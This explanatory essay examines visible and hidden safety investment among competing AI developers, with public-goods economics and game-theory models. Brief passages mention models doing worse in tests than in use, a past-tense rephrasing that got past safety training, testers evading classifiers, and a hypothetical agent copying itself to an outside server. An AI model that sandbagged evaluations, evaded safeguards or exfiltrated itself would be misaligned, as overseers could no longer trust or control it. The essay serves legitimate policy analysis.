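# Visible and hidden safety investment among competing AI developers

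## What developers invest in safety and what outsiders can see

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, use some of their resources to keep those systems from doing harm. A safety input is anything a developer uses or gives up for this purpose, such as staff, computing power, testing time, safeguards or an earlier release date. Some inputs are visible, meaning that rivals, customers or regulators can observe them well enough to react. Others are hidden, meaning that outsiders can observe them only late and roughly, or not at all. "Hidden" does not imply wrongdoing, since most of what happens inside any company is hidden in this sense. Because developers compete for customers, staff and investment, each one's safety decisions may depend on what it believes the others are doing.

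Suppose two developers, A and B, have both publicly pledged to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release, and A withdraws its pledge. B must then decide what to do with its testing, which outsiders can partly follow, and with its safety staff and their computing power, which outsiders mostly can't. B could conclude that A will release models sooner, making four weeks of testing too long a delay. It could also conclude that worried customers have lost a supplier they trusted, so careful testing will now attract business. Or it could decide that because A is less careful, B's safety research is more valuable to everyone, including B. This last view treats safety partly as a public good, a benefit from which nobody can exclude others.

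No known study directly measures what a real developer does with its hidden safety work in this position. There is only theory and indirect evidence, and both are easy to misread unless one is careful about what A has actually withdrawn.

### Pledge, input and result

A public pledge is a promise about safety inputs, such as testing. Developer A may or may not change its testing when it withdraws its pledge, and neither the pledge nor the testing is a direct measure of how safe A's models turn out to be.

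A developer's public safety commitments can differ greatly from the resources it provides, as OpenAI's Superalignment team shows. In July 2023 OpenAI announced the team, which was to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who say that it never came close to that share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Tech Brew, relaying later reporting by the New Yorker, put the actual share at around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had ever told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or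 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team.

Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The case is still useful because the promise was public from the first day, but outsiders learned what resources the team had received only ten months later, from people who feared losing their jobs or shares. Despite the reported shortfall, the team produced research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one.

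A developer can also weaken its public commitments without reducing its safety work. Developer A might drop its pledge because the word "every" covered trivial updates, or because its lawyers disliked the liability, and still test exactly as before. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four leading developers retreated from promises to pause development, but the new wording alone doesn't show whether any of them changed their safety staff or testing.

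A developer can also keep a pledge to test every model and still test badly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, list reasons why test results are a poor guide to behaviour in use: many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they claim to measure, models sometimes perform worse in a test than elsewhere, and users have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that tests built on single prompts may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

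Bengio and colleagues mention one study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They also note that few outsiders have assessed whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks, the published policies that state which capabilities trigger which safeguards. B therefore has little general evidence about how often pledges turn into inputs to help it guess what A's withdrawal means for A's testing. It has to look at the inputs themselves, as far as it can see them.

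### What outsiders can observe

The table orders six main safety inputs from most visible to most hidden. The order is a judgement, since outsiders can see only part of most inputs.

| Safety input | Who can observe it | When | How accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | Anyone with an account | From release day | Well for refusals, poorly for the filters and account checks behind them |
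| Pre-deployment testing | Readers of the developer's reports; outside evaluators under confidentiality terms | Release day; evaluators some weeks earlier | Fairly well for which tests took place, poorly for the effort behind them |
| Delay | Everyone, if the developer announces it | At the announcement, or months afterwards | Fairly well for its length, poorly for the reason |
| Alignment research (work on making models pursue the aims their developers intend) | Readers of published papers; staff for the rest | Months after the work | Roughly for output, hardly at all for staff and computing power |
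| Monitoring of internal use | Staff, chosen evaluators, to some extent regulators | Mostly after the fact | Roughly, and largely on the developer's word |
| Security of model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy to run the model) | The developer's security staff | Perhaps after a theft | Very poorly |

Refusals are among the more visible results of a developer's safety investment. A rival can check on the day a new model is released whether it refuses to help with a cyberattack, but cannot inspect the safeguards behind the refusal. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful content. With this access, the testers found several ways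 around the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

For testing before release, outsiders depend mostly on the developer's own account. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a review of thirty AI agents whose developers shared plenty of data on what the agents can do but withheld evidence of their safety practices. Outside evaluators get access before the public does, on terms the developer sets. The fullest source on those terms is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that graded nine developers and sent them a survey, which five answered. OpenAI wrote that evaluators' pre-release results need its approval or fall under a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind wrote that it has the final say over what its model reports contain. It also disclosed very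 minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release. The summary of the model's published report did not mention these changes, which may well have been harmless.

Delays are often hard for outsiders to observe. In a November 2026 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI reports that it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. An announcement like this makes a delay as visible as it can be, though the stated reason is still the company's own. When a developer announces nothing, outsiders see the delay only in hindsight. In a forum post from the same month, *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to compare the models available to most Anthropic employees with those open to the public. Between late February and late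 September 2026, the internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average on a capability index. Anthropic was using these models itself while the public waited, so delaying a model's release does not necessarily delay its use within the company.

Outsiders can see alignment research papers but very little of what went into them. When the Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff their safety teams employ, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without numbers. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) uses what she calls a rough estimate to suggest that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Epoch AI, a research organisation, divides Anthropic's 2025 expenses of $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion for research computing, $2.7 billion for running models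 for customers and $2.9 billion for staff. These sums include safety work but don't show how much was spent on it. Epoch AI's breakdowns for Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, also have no line for safety, although they draw on the detailed documents that both companies published for their stock-market listings.

Developers use their newest models for their own research and programming, and how they monitor this use is even harder to check. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, believe developers have many times failed to deploy internal safeguards. These accounts could both be true, since the first describes one company in November and the second describes a wider practice up to the start of October, but outsiders have no independent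 records to check either one.

Regulators see somewhat more. Charnock and colleagues note that a California law, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and that the European Union's code of practice asks developers to describe how they use a model. Neither specifies what information about internal deployments developers must provide. Judging the quality of a developer's internal monitoring requires closer access. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

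The security of model weights is the least visible investment of all. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a December 2026 commentary, Wiblin considers it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. Outsiders have little better evidence than opinions like this one, because a developer that described its defences in detail would help thieves, and a theft may leave no public trace.

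Visibility also depends on the observer, so the same input can be fairly visible to an evaluator and hidden from the competitor whose reaction is in question. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can get access to unreleased versions of models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. A rival learns only what the evaluators publish.

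Developers could make more of their safety investment visible. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work and publish how much goes to making models more capable. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, and estimate that further checks could reduce the error to about 6%. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer that revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use could push its competitors to speed up their own research.

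### How B can respond

Safety work can "substitute" for other safety work in two senses. In the first, one developer does more because another does less. Economists have a related formal term, strategic substitutes, for choices where one firm's cut makes more effort worthwhile for another. In the second, a single developer replaces visible work with hidden work, or the reverse, which can leave its total effort unchanged.

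Suppose B has 100 safety staff, of whom 40 run published tests and 60 do research and internal monitoring. After A cuts back, B moves 10 testers to research, leaving 30 people on visible work and 70 on hidden work. B has substituted hidden work for visible work, but its total is unchanged, so it has not made up for A's cut. Now suppose A's cut also leads B to hire 20 more researchers, bringing hidden work to 90 people and the total to 120. There is then substitution between the developers as well. An outsider who can count only the testers sees a fall from 40 to 30 in both cases, and will probably conclude that B has cut its safety work as A did.

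To work out which of these B would choose, game theorists start from its best response, the choice that serves B best given what it believes its rivals do. B knows that A has withdrawn a pledge but not whether A has stopped testing, so it responds to a guess about A's testing and a vaguer guess about A's research.

A's best response depends in turn on what B does. When every developer's choice is a best response to the others' choices, nobody gains by changing course alone, and the combination is an equilibrium. Suppose both developers test for four weeks, and A then drops to one. Each week of waiting could now lose B customers to a less cautious competitor, a risk that Bengio and colleagues also describe, so B's best response is two weeks. If A still prefers one week when B tests for two, neither changes again. Both might be happier if both tested for four weeks, but neither will go back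 to four by itself.

A cannot react to hidden inputs, such as a change in B's research staff that it never learns about. B may have good reasons to make such a change, but influencing A isn't one of them unless A finds out.

B's visible and hidden safety work can each rise or fall. Both rise if B thinks A's withdrawal has made a disaster more likely and that its own effort would help prevent one, but B may have to cut both if it needs the staff and chips to keep up with A's releases. B might also shorten its tests to match A's release dates and move the freed staff to safety research, which doesn't delay launches. Or it might try to win A's worried customers by publishing longer tests, and pay for them from the safety research budget. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the length of B's tests whether its hidden research is growing or shrinking.

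## Which safety inputs are public goods

How B responds to A's withdrawal depends partly on who benefits from B's safety work. Developers may keep most of the benefit of the safety work they pay for, or only a small part, with the rest going to rivals and the public. Economists use two properties to tell these cases apart.

A good is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable if nobody can stop others from using it. Paul Samuelson defined collective goods by non-rivalry in 1954, and Richard Musgrave proposed non-excludability as a criterion in 1959. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, economists now usually require both properties in a public good. National defence has both, while a bowl of rice has neither and is therefore a private good. A film in a cinema is non-rival but excludable, which economists call a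 club good, because the whole audience can watch it but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket.

A good can move from one category to another. Radio was a public good until digital technology let broadcasters block listeners who hadn't paid. An unpublished safety technique is excludable because only the company's own staff can use it. It becomes a public good when the company publishes it, so developers often decide whether their safety work is a public good.

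Work can also help outsiders without being a public good. A beekeeper sells honey, which is a private good, and the bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard for free. Economists call such side effects externalities, and much safety work has them.

### Who benefits from each input

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) separates safety knowledge from the resources that produce it. Staff and computing power are rival and excludable, since a researcher who works for one company can't spend the same hours working for another. The knowledge the researcher produces is non-rival, and it tends to spread through the field even when a company tries to withhold it for a while.

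A published alignment method is the clearest public good among the safety inputs. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, published in 2017, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, notes that developers have refined the method extensively and still rely on it. Whoever funds such a method keeps a head start and a staff who know how to use it. Rivals only have to read the paper and implement the method, and the public gets safer models from every developer that adopts it. However, Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also makes models more capable, which gives a developer a private reason to do the work and a reason not to publish it.

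A shared evaluation, such as a set of tests for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, is almost as public. The developer that designs it gains little advantage over its rivals beyond some influence over what the industry measures. Rivals avoid the cost of designing their own tests, though each must still pay to run them. But a published test can become less informative, because developers can train their models on the questions. If the designer keeps some questions secret to prevent this, the evaluation becomes partly excludable.

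A developer that tests its own model learns mostly about that model. It keeps the commercial benefit of catching faults before customers do. Rivals gain little unless the developer publishes a weakness that their models share. The public gains protection if the developer acts on the results, but how much depends on the fault. Fixing a bug in a spreadsheet feature mainly helps the developer and its customers, while stopping the model from giving useful advice on spreading a pathogen protects people who have never used it.

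Developers often capture even less of the benefit from safeguards on a deployed model. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents does nothing for most customers, who may notice it only when it blocks a harmless chemistry question. It gives the developer some protection from lawsuits and scandal, but most of the benefit goes to possible victims. The same is true of safeguards against sexual images of people who haven't consented. Bengio and colleagues note that the victims of these images suffer the psychological and social harm. The public may also lose part of the protection if an attacker can switch to a rival's model, as developers point out in their own safety frameworks.

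Securing model weights benefits the developer much more. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model almost for free. A developer therefore has good reason to protect its weights even if it ignores the public. But a thief could also remove the safeguards and use the model for attacks, and a developer that counts only its own losses will leave this harm out of its security budget. The developer's rivals also benefit from its security if the thief would otherwise have competed with them all.

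Incident reports may benefit the developer that produces them less than any other safety input. Suppose B discovers that one of its AI agents has copied itself to an outside server. If B publishes a detailed account, its rivals can check their own agents for the same behaviour, and regulators learn what to look for. B already knows about the problem, so publishing mostly brings it bad press and perhaps a lawsuit. B might instead share the report only with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The report would then be a club good, useful to members but not to others who might need the warning. Bengio and colleagues note that California's SB 53 now sets requirements for incident reporting.

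The industry's reputation is a public good among developers. Customers often know more about an industry's record than about the quality of a particular product, so a careless company can benefit from its competitors' care. Trout's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which turned the public and regulators against the whole American nuclear industry. Plant owners decided that they were "hostages of each other" and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and sends their operators report cards. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but operators must also be members to get cover from the industry's mutual insurer, and federal regulators can still revoke a licence.

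Trout counts this as an unusually successful case of self-regulation and expects AI developers to face the same problem. The nuclear operators acted only after the accident, though a 1975 law had already made them share the excess losses from any major one. The comparison is weak in one respect, because an electricity customer can't easily switch from one reactor to another, while a company that stops trusting A's models can buy B's. A's scandal might therefore hurt B if customers turn away from AI altogether, or help B if they switch to it.

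### A measure that no developer buys

A safety measure can be worth more than it costs and still go unbought. Suppose a measure costs $10 million and would save each of three developers $6 million and people outside the industry $40 million. The total benefit is 3 × 6 + 40 = $58 million. A developer that buys the measure alone pays $10 million and gains $6 million, so it loses $4 million. The three developers together gain $18 million, which is $8 million more than the cost.

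The three developers could share the cost, but each would rather let the others pay. The table shows A's net result if the developers that pay split the cost equally and the measure, once bought, protects all three.

| Other developers that pay | A's result if it pays | A's result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 − 10 = −$4 million | 0 |
| One | 6 − 5 = $1 million | $6 million |
| Both | 6 − 3.33 = $2.67 million | $6 million |

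In every row, A does better by not paying. B and C face the same choice, so nobody pays and all three miss out on $2.67 million. Economists call A's behaviour free riding, which means contributing less because others' contributions already provide the benefit.

The developers could solve this with a contract under which nobody pays unless all three do. If A refused to sign, it would get nothing, so it would prefer to pay its share. But the contract leaves out the $40 million that outsiders gain. If the measure cost $30 million, the developers would reject it because it would save them only $18 million combined, even though it would be worth $58 million in total.

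A single developer may also benefit enough from a safety measure to pay for all of it. If A stood to save $12 million and B and C $3 million each, A would buy the $10 million measure by itself and its rivals would benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states might be in this position with AI safety, and the same could be true of a developer with a large market share.

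### Three ways contributions combine

In this example one purchase protects everyone, but other safety work protects people only if every developer does it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules, under which the level of a public good depends on the total of all contributions, only the smallest, or only the largest. The table applies each rule to three developers whose efforts are 2, 5 and 9 on a common scale, and matches the rules to safety inputs. The matching is a judgement, since Hirshleifer wrote about public goods in general.

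| What counts | Protection from efforts of 2, 5 and 9 | If the 5 becomes a 6 | Safety inputs that roughly fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total | 16 | 17 | Incident reports; testing and safeguards against accidents that differ from model to model |
| The weakest | 2 | 2 | Weight security; safeguards against attackers who can choose among models |
| The best | 9 | 9 | Published alignment methods; shared evaluations |

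If one developer publishes an excellent way to detect deception in models, a worse method from another adds little. Each developer may therefore wait for another to do the expensive work. Hirshleifer found that contributors to a public good would fall further short of the ideal amount when only the best contribution counts than when contributions add up.

He found that the shortfall is much milder when only the weakest contribution counts. Suppose that A, B and C have similar models, and that a thief who steals any one of them can do equal harm to all three companies. Each company saves $6 million, but only if all three spend $3 million each on security. If A and B have paid, C gains $6 million by spending $3 million, so it pays too. There is still a risk that nobody starts, because if A expects B and C to spend nothing, it won't waste its own $3 million. Varian shows in *System Reliability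 and Free Riding* that many levels of effort can be stable for this reason, though he expects the parties to settle on the highest, which they all prefer.

Experimental evidence supports the ranking. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute one after another under each rule. The results strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding is least common when the weakest contribution counts and most common when the best counts. Choosing contributions in an experiment is very different from setting a company's security budget, but the result suggests that people respond to the rule as well as to the cost.

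The milder shortfall also depends on the developers being alike. In Varian's model, the party with the lowest benefit relative to its cost sets the level for everyone. If C is a small company with little to lose from a theft, it might spend $1 million where A and B would spend $3 million, and thieves would go to C. The extra security at A and B would still protect their own investments, but it would do almost nothing for the public. Varian also finds that when parties differ in their costs, adding more parties makes such a system less reliable, because the highest cost in the group tends to rise. By this reasoning, protecting the public from theft becomes harder as more developers reach the same capability.

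When safety depends on total effort, Varian's simple model predicts an outcome as bad as when safety depends on the single best effort. The party that gains most relative to its cost does all the work. If the parties are identical, total effort stays the same however many join, although the ideal amount rises because more parties benefit.

The risk of accidents from separate models follows the total rule quite closely. Suppose that A's model and B's model each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster over some period. The probability that neither does is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the probability of at least one disaster is 1.99%. This is slightly below the 2% sum because both models cause a disaster in 0.01% of cases. With ten such models, the probability of at least one disaster is about 9.6%.

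A disaster that would harm every developer, whichever one causes it, is a shared hazard. Suppose developers A and B each have an independent 1% risk of causing such a disaster, which makes the joint risk 1.99%. If B halves its own risk, the joint risk falls to about 1.5%, and if B eliminates its risk, A's 1% remains. B pays for the whole reduction, while A and the public share the benefit.

Real risks may not be independent. Bengio and colleagues report evidence that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, and so may have the same vulnerabilities. In the extreme case, A's and B's models would fail in exactly the same circumstances, and the chance of at least one disaster would be 1% instead of 1.99%. But B could then repair its own model perfectly without lowering that 1%, because A's would still fail. The chance of at least one disaster would therefore depend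 on whichever developer made the weaker safety effort, and B could lower it only by getting the repair to A, for example by publishing it.

### Research spillovers and diffuse harm

Economists call it a spillover when one company's research benefits others that didn't pay for it. Trout argues that AI safety research is especially prone to spillovers because it produces ideas and algorithms, which are easier to copy than machines or buildings. He expects the problem to be worst for exploratory research, such as attempts to build systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees. A developer can often recover the cost of small improvements to its current training methods because they make its product better. A new way of building AI would cost far more upfront and might fail, and if it worked and its inventor published it, rivals could use it too.

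Competition can discourage such research even without spillovers, because a discovery costs a small company as much as a large one. Suppose a safety improvement costs $12 million to develop and is worth 30 cents per user. A single company with 100 million users would gain $30 million and develop it. If three companies divided the same users equally, each would gain only $10 million, so none would develop the improvement, even if it could keep the discovery secret.

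Secrecy reduces spillovers from safety research. If B keeps a safety technique to itself, it gets more of the commercial benefit, which can make the research more attractive to fund. But the public benefits less, because A's models remain as dangerous as before. B's work also becomes harder for outsiders to see.

Diffuse harm is a separate reason for under-investment. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less incentive to prevent harm when it is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. A court may struggle to decide whether a harmful answer was the fault of the company that trained the model, the company that built an application on it, or the user. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) had already argued more generally that companies spend too little on safety if harming others doesn't lead to lost revenue, fines, lawsuits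 or damage to their reputation. It also noted that companies have an incentive to underspend when customers can't find out how safe a product is.

Some harms would be too large for a developer to pay for even if a court held it fully responsible. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Halving that chance is worth $5 billion to society on average. The company can lose no more than it owns, so the same reduction is worth at most $500 million to its owners. They would reject a safety measure that achieved it but cost $1 billion. Trout calls companies in this position judgment-proof and cites environmental accidents as strong evidence of the effect.

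The evidence from AI is much thinner. The previous edition of Bengio and colleagues' report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and based its concern on economic theory and research in other fields. The research in other fields is also mixed. Trout cites one study that found more pollution control in industries with fewer competitors, and later work that contradicted it. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said that safety research should be given more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, and Trout infers that catastrophic risks are more neglected. The survey doesn't measure what developers spend, only what experts think they should do.

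### Safety that customers pay for

A sceptic could reply that much of this work isn't a public good. Businesses want models that give correct answers, follow instructions and don't leak their data. Developers that provide such models win customers, so they have the same reason to invest in these qualities as carmakers have to invest in good brakes. Trout accepts this for a large class of accidents. A company whose chatbot invents a refund policy may have to honour it, and will look for a more reliable supplier. Trout expects whichever developer stops its models inventing answers to gain a substantial advantage. Competition could even cause overinvestment here, if developers with similar products spend heavily just to take customers from one another.

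The objection is strong for tests of accuracy, protection of customers' data and safeguards against embarrassing answers. It also applies to any alignment research that makes models follow instructions better, and to part of weight security, since the developer is protecting its own property. The market for these things isn't perfect, though. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models everyday errors and finds that a company supplying a model to competing businesses may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work.

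The objection is much weaker when the victims aren't customers. A buyer of writing software gains nothing noticeable from a filter that stops a stranger from planning a poison attack. The objection also fails for incident reports, which help mainly other developers and the public, and for research on dangers that current products don't yet pose. Rare disasters are a problem for the objection even when customers would be among the victims, because a buyer can use a model for years without learning whether its chance of causing one is 1% or 0.1%. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that a developer's concern for users' trust might outweigh short-term competitive pressure, but that concern can protect the public only from dangers that users know about or that the developer expects them to discover.

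The same team can produce both kinds of benefit. B's 40 testers might spend half their time looking for wrong answers and half checking whether the model will help with weapons. If B had them look only for wrong answers, its customers would get a better product, but the public would lose a protection that most people didn't know about.

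## When a rival's cut raises or lowers a developer's own effort

A's cut can leave B much worse off without giving B any reason to change its safety work. B's decision depends on whether the cut changes its marginal payoff, which is the benefit of its next unit of effort. Suppose B tests its models for four weeks. If A's cut makes a fifth week more valuable to B, B should test for longer. If the cut makes the fourth week less valuable, B may want to test for less time.

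In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) used this marginal payoff to distinguish strategic substitutes from strategic complements. Two firms' choices are strategic substitutes if more effort by one lowers the other's marginal payoff, and strategic complements if it raises it. The cross-partial derivative of B's payoff with respect to A's and B's efforts is negative for substitutes and positive for complements. A cut by A therefore gives B a reason to do more if their efforts are substitutes and less if they are complements.

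Bulow and colleagues wrote about prices and output. They found that a firm may respond to a rival's cut with either a cut or an increase of its own, whether the firms compete on price or on quantity. Similarly, intense competition between AI developers doesn't show whether B will respond to A's cut with more safety work or less.

A rival's cut can bring a developer more business without increasing what it would gain from extra testing. Suppose B wins $3 million of business for every week by which its testing exceeds A's, and both test for four weeks. If A cuts two weeks, B gains $6 million without doing anything. A fifth week would still bring in another $3 million, as it would have before the cut, so B has no new reason to test for longer. If customers want the most careful supplier, regardless of the size of its lead, B could cut to three weeks and keep them all. A's cut gives B a commercial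 reason to do more only if it makes extra testing win more business than before, perhaps because more customers are now comparing suppliers.

### An example with one visible input

This example uses invented numbers to show how the response works. Developers A and B choose amounts a and b of a single safety input, and each can see the other's choice. B gains 12(a + b) − (a + b)²/2 from their combined effort, so each extra unit of safety helps it less than the one before. B's own effort costs it b²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. A's gain is the same, and its effort costs it a²/2.

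B should add effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. An extra unit brings in 12 − (a + b) and costs b. Setting these equal gives B's best response, b = (12 − a)/2. By the same reasoning, A's best response is a = (12 − b)/2. Both conditions hold only when each developer chooses 4, for a total of 8.

Now suppose A drops to 2, perhaps because safety work has become more expensive for it. B's best response rises to (12 − 2)/2 = 5, and the total falls from 8 to 7. The slope of B's best response is −1/2, so B adds half a unit for every unit A removes. B stops at 5 because its marginal cost there, 5, equals its marginal benefit, 12 − 7 = 5.

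A may have an incentive to cut its effort even when its costs haven't changed. If A can commit to an effort of 2 before B chooses, B will choose 5. A's payoff then rises from 56 to 57.5 because B does more of the work, while B's payoff falls from 56 to 47. A developer could therefore use a public withdrawal to pass work to a rival, provided that the rival believes it and the two efforts are strategic substitutes.

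So far B loses nothing by being more careful than A. In practice, B might lose customers if A starts selling while B is still testing. Suppose that whenever b is greater than a, B loses business worth (k/2)(b − a)², where k measures how sensitive its sales are to the gap. With k = 4, B loses 2 when the gap is one unit and 8 when it is two units, which is as much as B spends on four units of effort.

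B's best response is now b = (12 + (k − 1)a)/(k + 2) as long as B is at least as careful as A. With k = 4, both developers can still start at 4, since neither is ahead. But when A drops to 2, B falls to (12 + 6)/6 = 3, and the total is 5 instead of 7.

The slope of B's response to A's effort is (k − 1)/(k + 2), which changes sign at k = 1. Each unit A cuts lowers total safety, so B's next unit is worth 1 more as protection, but it also costs B another k in lost business. B therefore raises its effort if k is below 1 and lowers it if k is above 1. The table shows B's response for several values of k when A drops from 4 to 2.

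| k | Slope of B's response | B's new effort | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

B never cuts its effort by as much as A does, because the slope stays below 1 however large k is. At k = 1, B doesn't react at all because two opposite pressures on it cancel out, though an observer might conclude that B is ignoring its rival.

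The value of k also determines whether A can gain by cutting first. With k = 4, A's cut to 2 leads B to cut to 3 and reduces A's payoff from 56 to 45.5, or to 47.5 if A wins all the business that B loses. A developer that understood this would be much less keen to announce a cut. Bulow and colleagues found that in ordinary markets, too, an aggressive move may help or hurt the firm that makes it, depending on whether its rivals' choices are substitutes or complements.

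If A instead goes up from 4 to 6, B is the less careful developer, so it loses no business and returns to its original best response, (12 − 6)/2 = 3. With k = 4, B therefore drops to 3 whether A cuts to 2 or rises to 6. This odd result depends on the assumption that B loses no customers by being less careful than A. If B did lose customers that way, it would have a reason to follow A upwards too.

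### When efforts don't simply add up

The example assumes that protection depends on total effort. The slope is very different if only the weakest or the best contribution counts. If protection depends on whichever developer does less, with the same gains and costs and k = 0, B has no reason to do more than A, since the extra effort would protect nobody. B matches A exactly up to 6, the most it would want to do in any case, so the slope is 1 over that range. If both are at 4 and A drops to 2, B also drops to 2, although it had no customers to lose.

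If only the highest effort counts, B either does nothing or provides all the protection itself. Working alone, B would choose an effort of 6 and get a payoff of 36. It prefers to rely on A as long as A's effort is above about 3.5. If A cuts its effort from 6 to 4, B still does nothing and protection falls to 4. If A cuts to 2 instead, B raises its own effort from 0 to 6 and protection stays at 6. B might therefore ignore a moderate cut to A's published alignment project but fully replace a project that A had nearly abandoned.

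When each developer's model can cause an accident separately, a cut in A's safety effort gives B little reason to change its own. Suppose a disaster caused by either developer would cost B $100 billion, and B can reduce its own chance of causing one by a percentage point. This helps B only if A doesn't cause the disaster anyway. If A's risk is 1%, the reduction is worth 0.01 × 0.99 × $100 billion = $990 million to B. If A's cut doubles its risk to 2%, the same reduction is worth $980 million. A's cut makes B's precautions slightly less valuable, so the two efforts are weak strategic complements.

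A shared hazard is therefore not enough reason for B to work harder when A becomes more dangerous. B does have a reason if its work can make A's models safer, for example through a method that A adopts. It also has one if both developers contribute to a common stock of safety knowledge and A's cut leaves useful, fairly easy work undone. But if A's cut affects only A's own testing, and B's extra testing would affect only B's models, B's fear of a disaster gives it almost no reason to test more.

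### How much of a cut others replace

The standard theory of voluntary contributions concerns public goods that depend on total effort. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) studied people who divide their wealth between private consumption and a public good. They showed that a small redistribution of wealth among the contributors doesn't change the total amount of the public good, because those who lose wealth give less and the others give more by the same total amount.

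Suppose A and B each have $90 million to divide between their products and a shared safety good, and each wants to maximise its product spending multiplied by the total safety spending. Each then spends $30 million on safety and $60 million on its product, so the safety total is $60 million. If A loses $15 million of revenue to B, A does best by spending $15 million on safety, and B by spending $45 million. The safety total is still $60 million, and each developer still spends $60 million on its product.

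If no revenue moves and A chooses to cut its safety spending by $15 million, B raises its own from $30 million to $37.5 million, and their total falls to $52.5 million. B replaces only half the cut because it still has only $90 million, so each extra dollar for safety comes out of its product budget, and it becomes more reluctant as that budget shrinks. A withdrawn pledge followed by less testing looks more like this case, unless A's customers also take their money to B.

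Lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the 1986 paper contain a formula for such partial replacement. Let W be the rate at which extra safety loses value to B as the total grows, and V the rate at which each further dollar of private spending gains value to B as B gives up more. When someone else provides one more unit of safety at no cost to B, B reduces its own contribution by W/(V + W). By the same logic, B adds the same amount when someone else provides one unit less. B therefore replaces half of a cut if V and W are equal, and all of it only if V is zero, meaning that each further dollar is no harder to give up than the last.

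Several rivals together make up more of a developer's cut than a single rival does. If the first example has three developers and no business to lose, each starts at 3, and B and C together make up two-thirds of a cut by A. With ten developers, the other nine make up nine-tenths. If k is large, however, adding developers doesn't help offset the cut, because each of them has a reason to reduce its own effort when A does.

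Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, prove a version of the neutrality result and explain that it holds only when money moves between parties that already contribute and none of them loses so much that it stops contributing. If $45 million moved from A to B in the budget example, A would spend nothing on safety and B would spend $67.5 million, which is more than the original total. Moving the money back would lower the total again. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Guest editor's introduction*, list among the 1986 paper's surprising results that making incomes more equal can reduce the amount of a public good. This does not show that AI should have one dominant developer, because the model leaves out the new dangers that such a developer might create.

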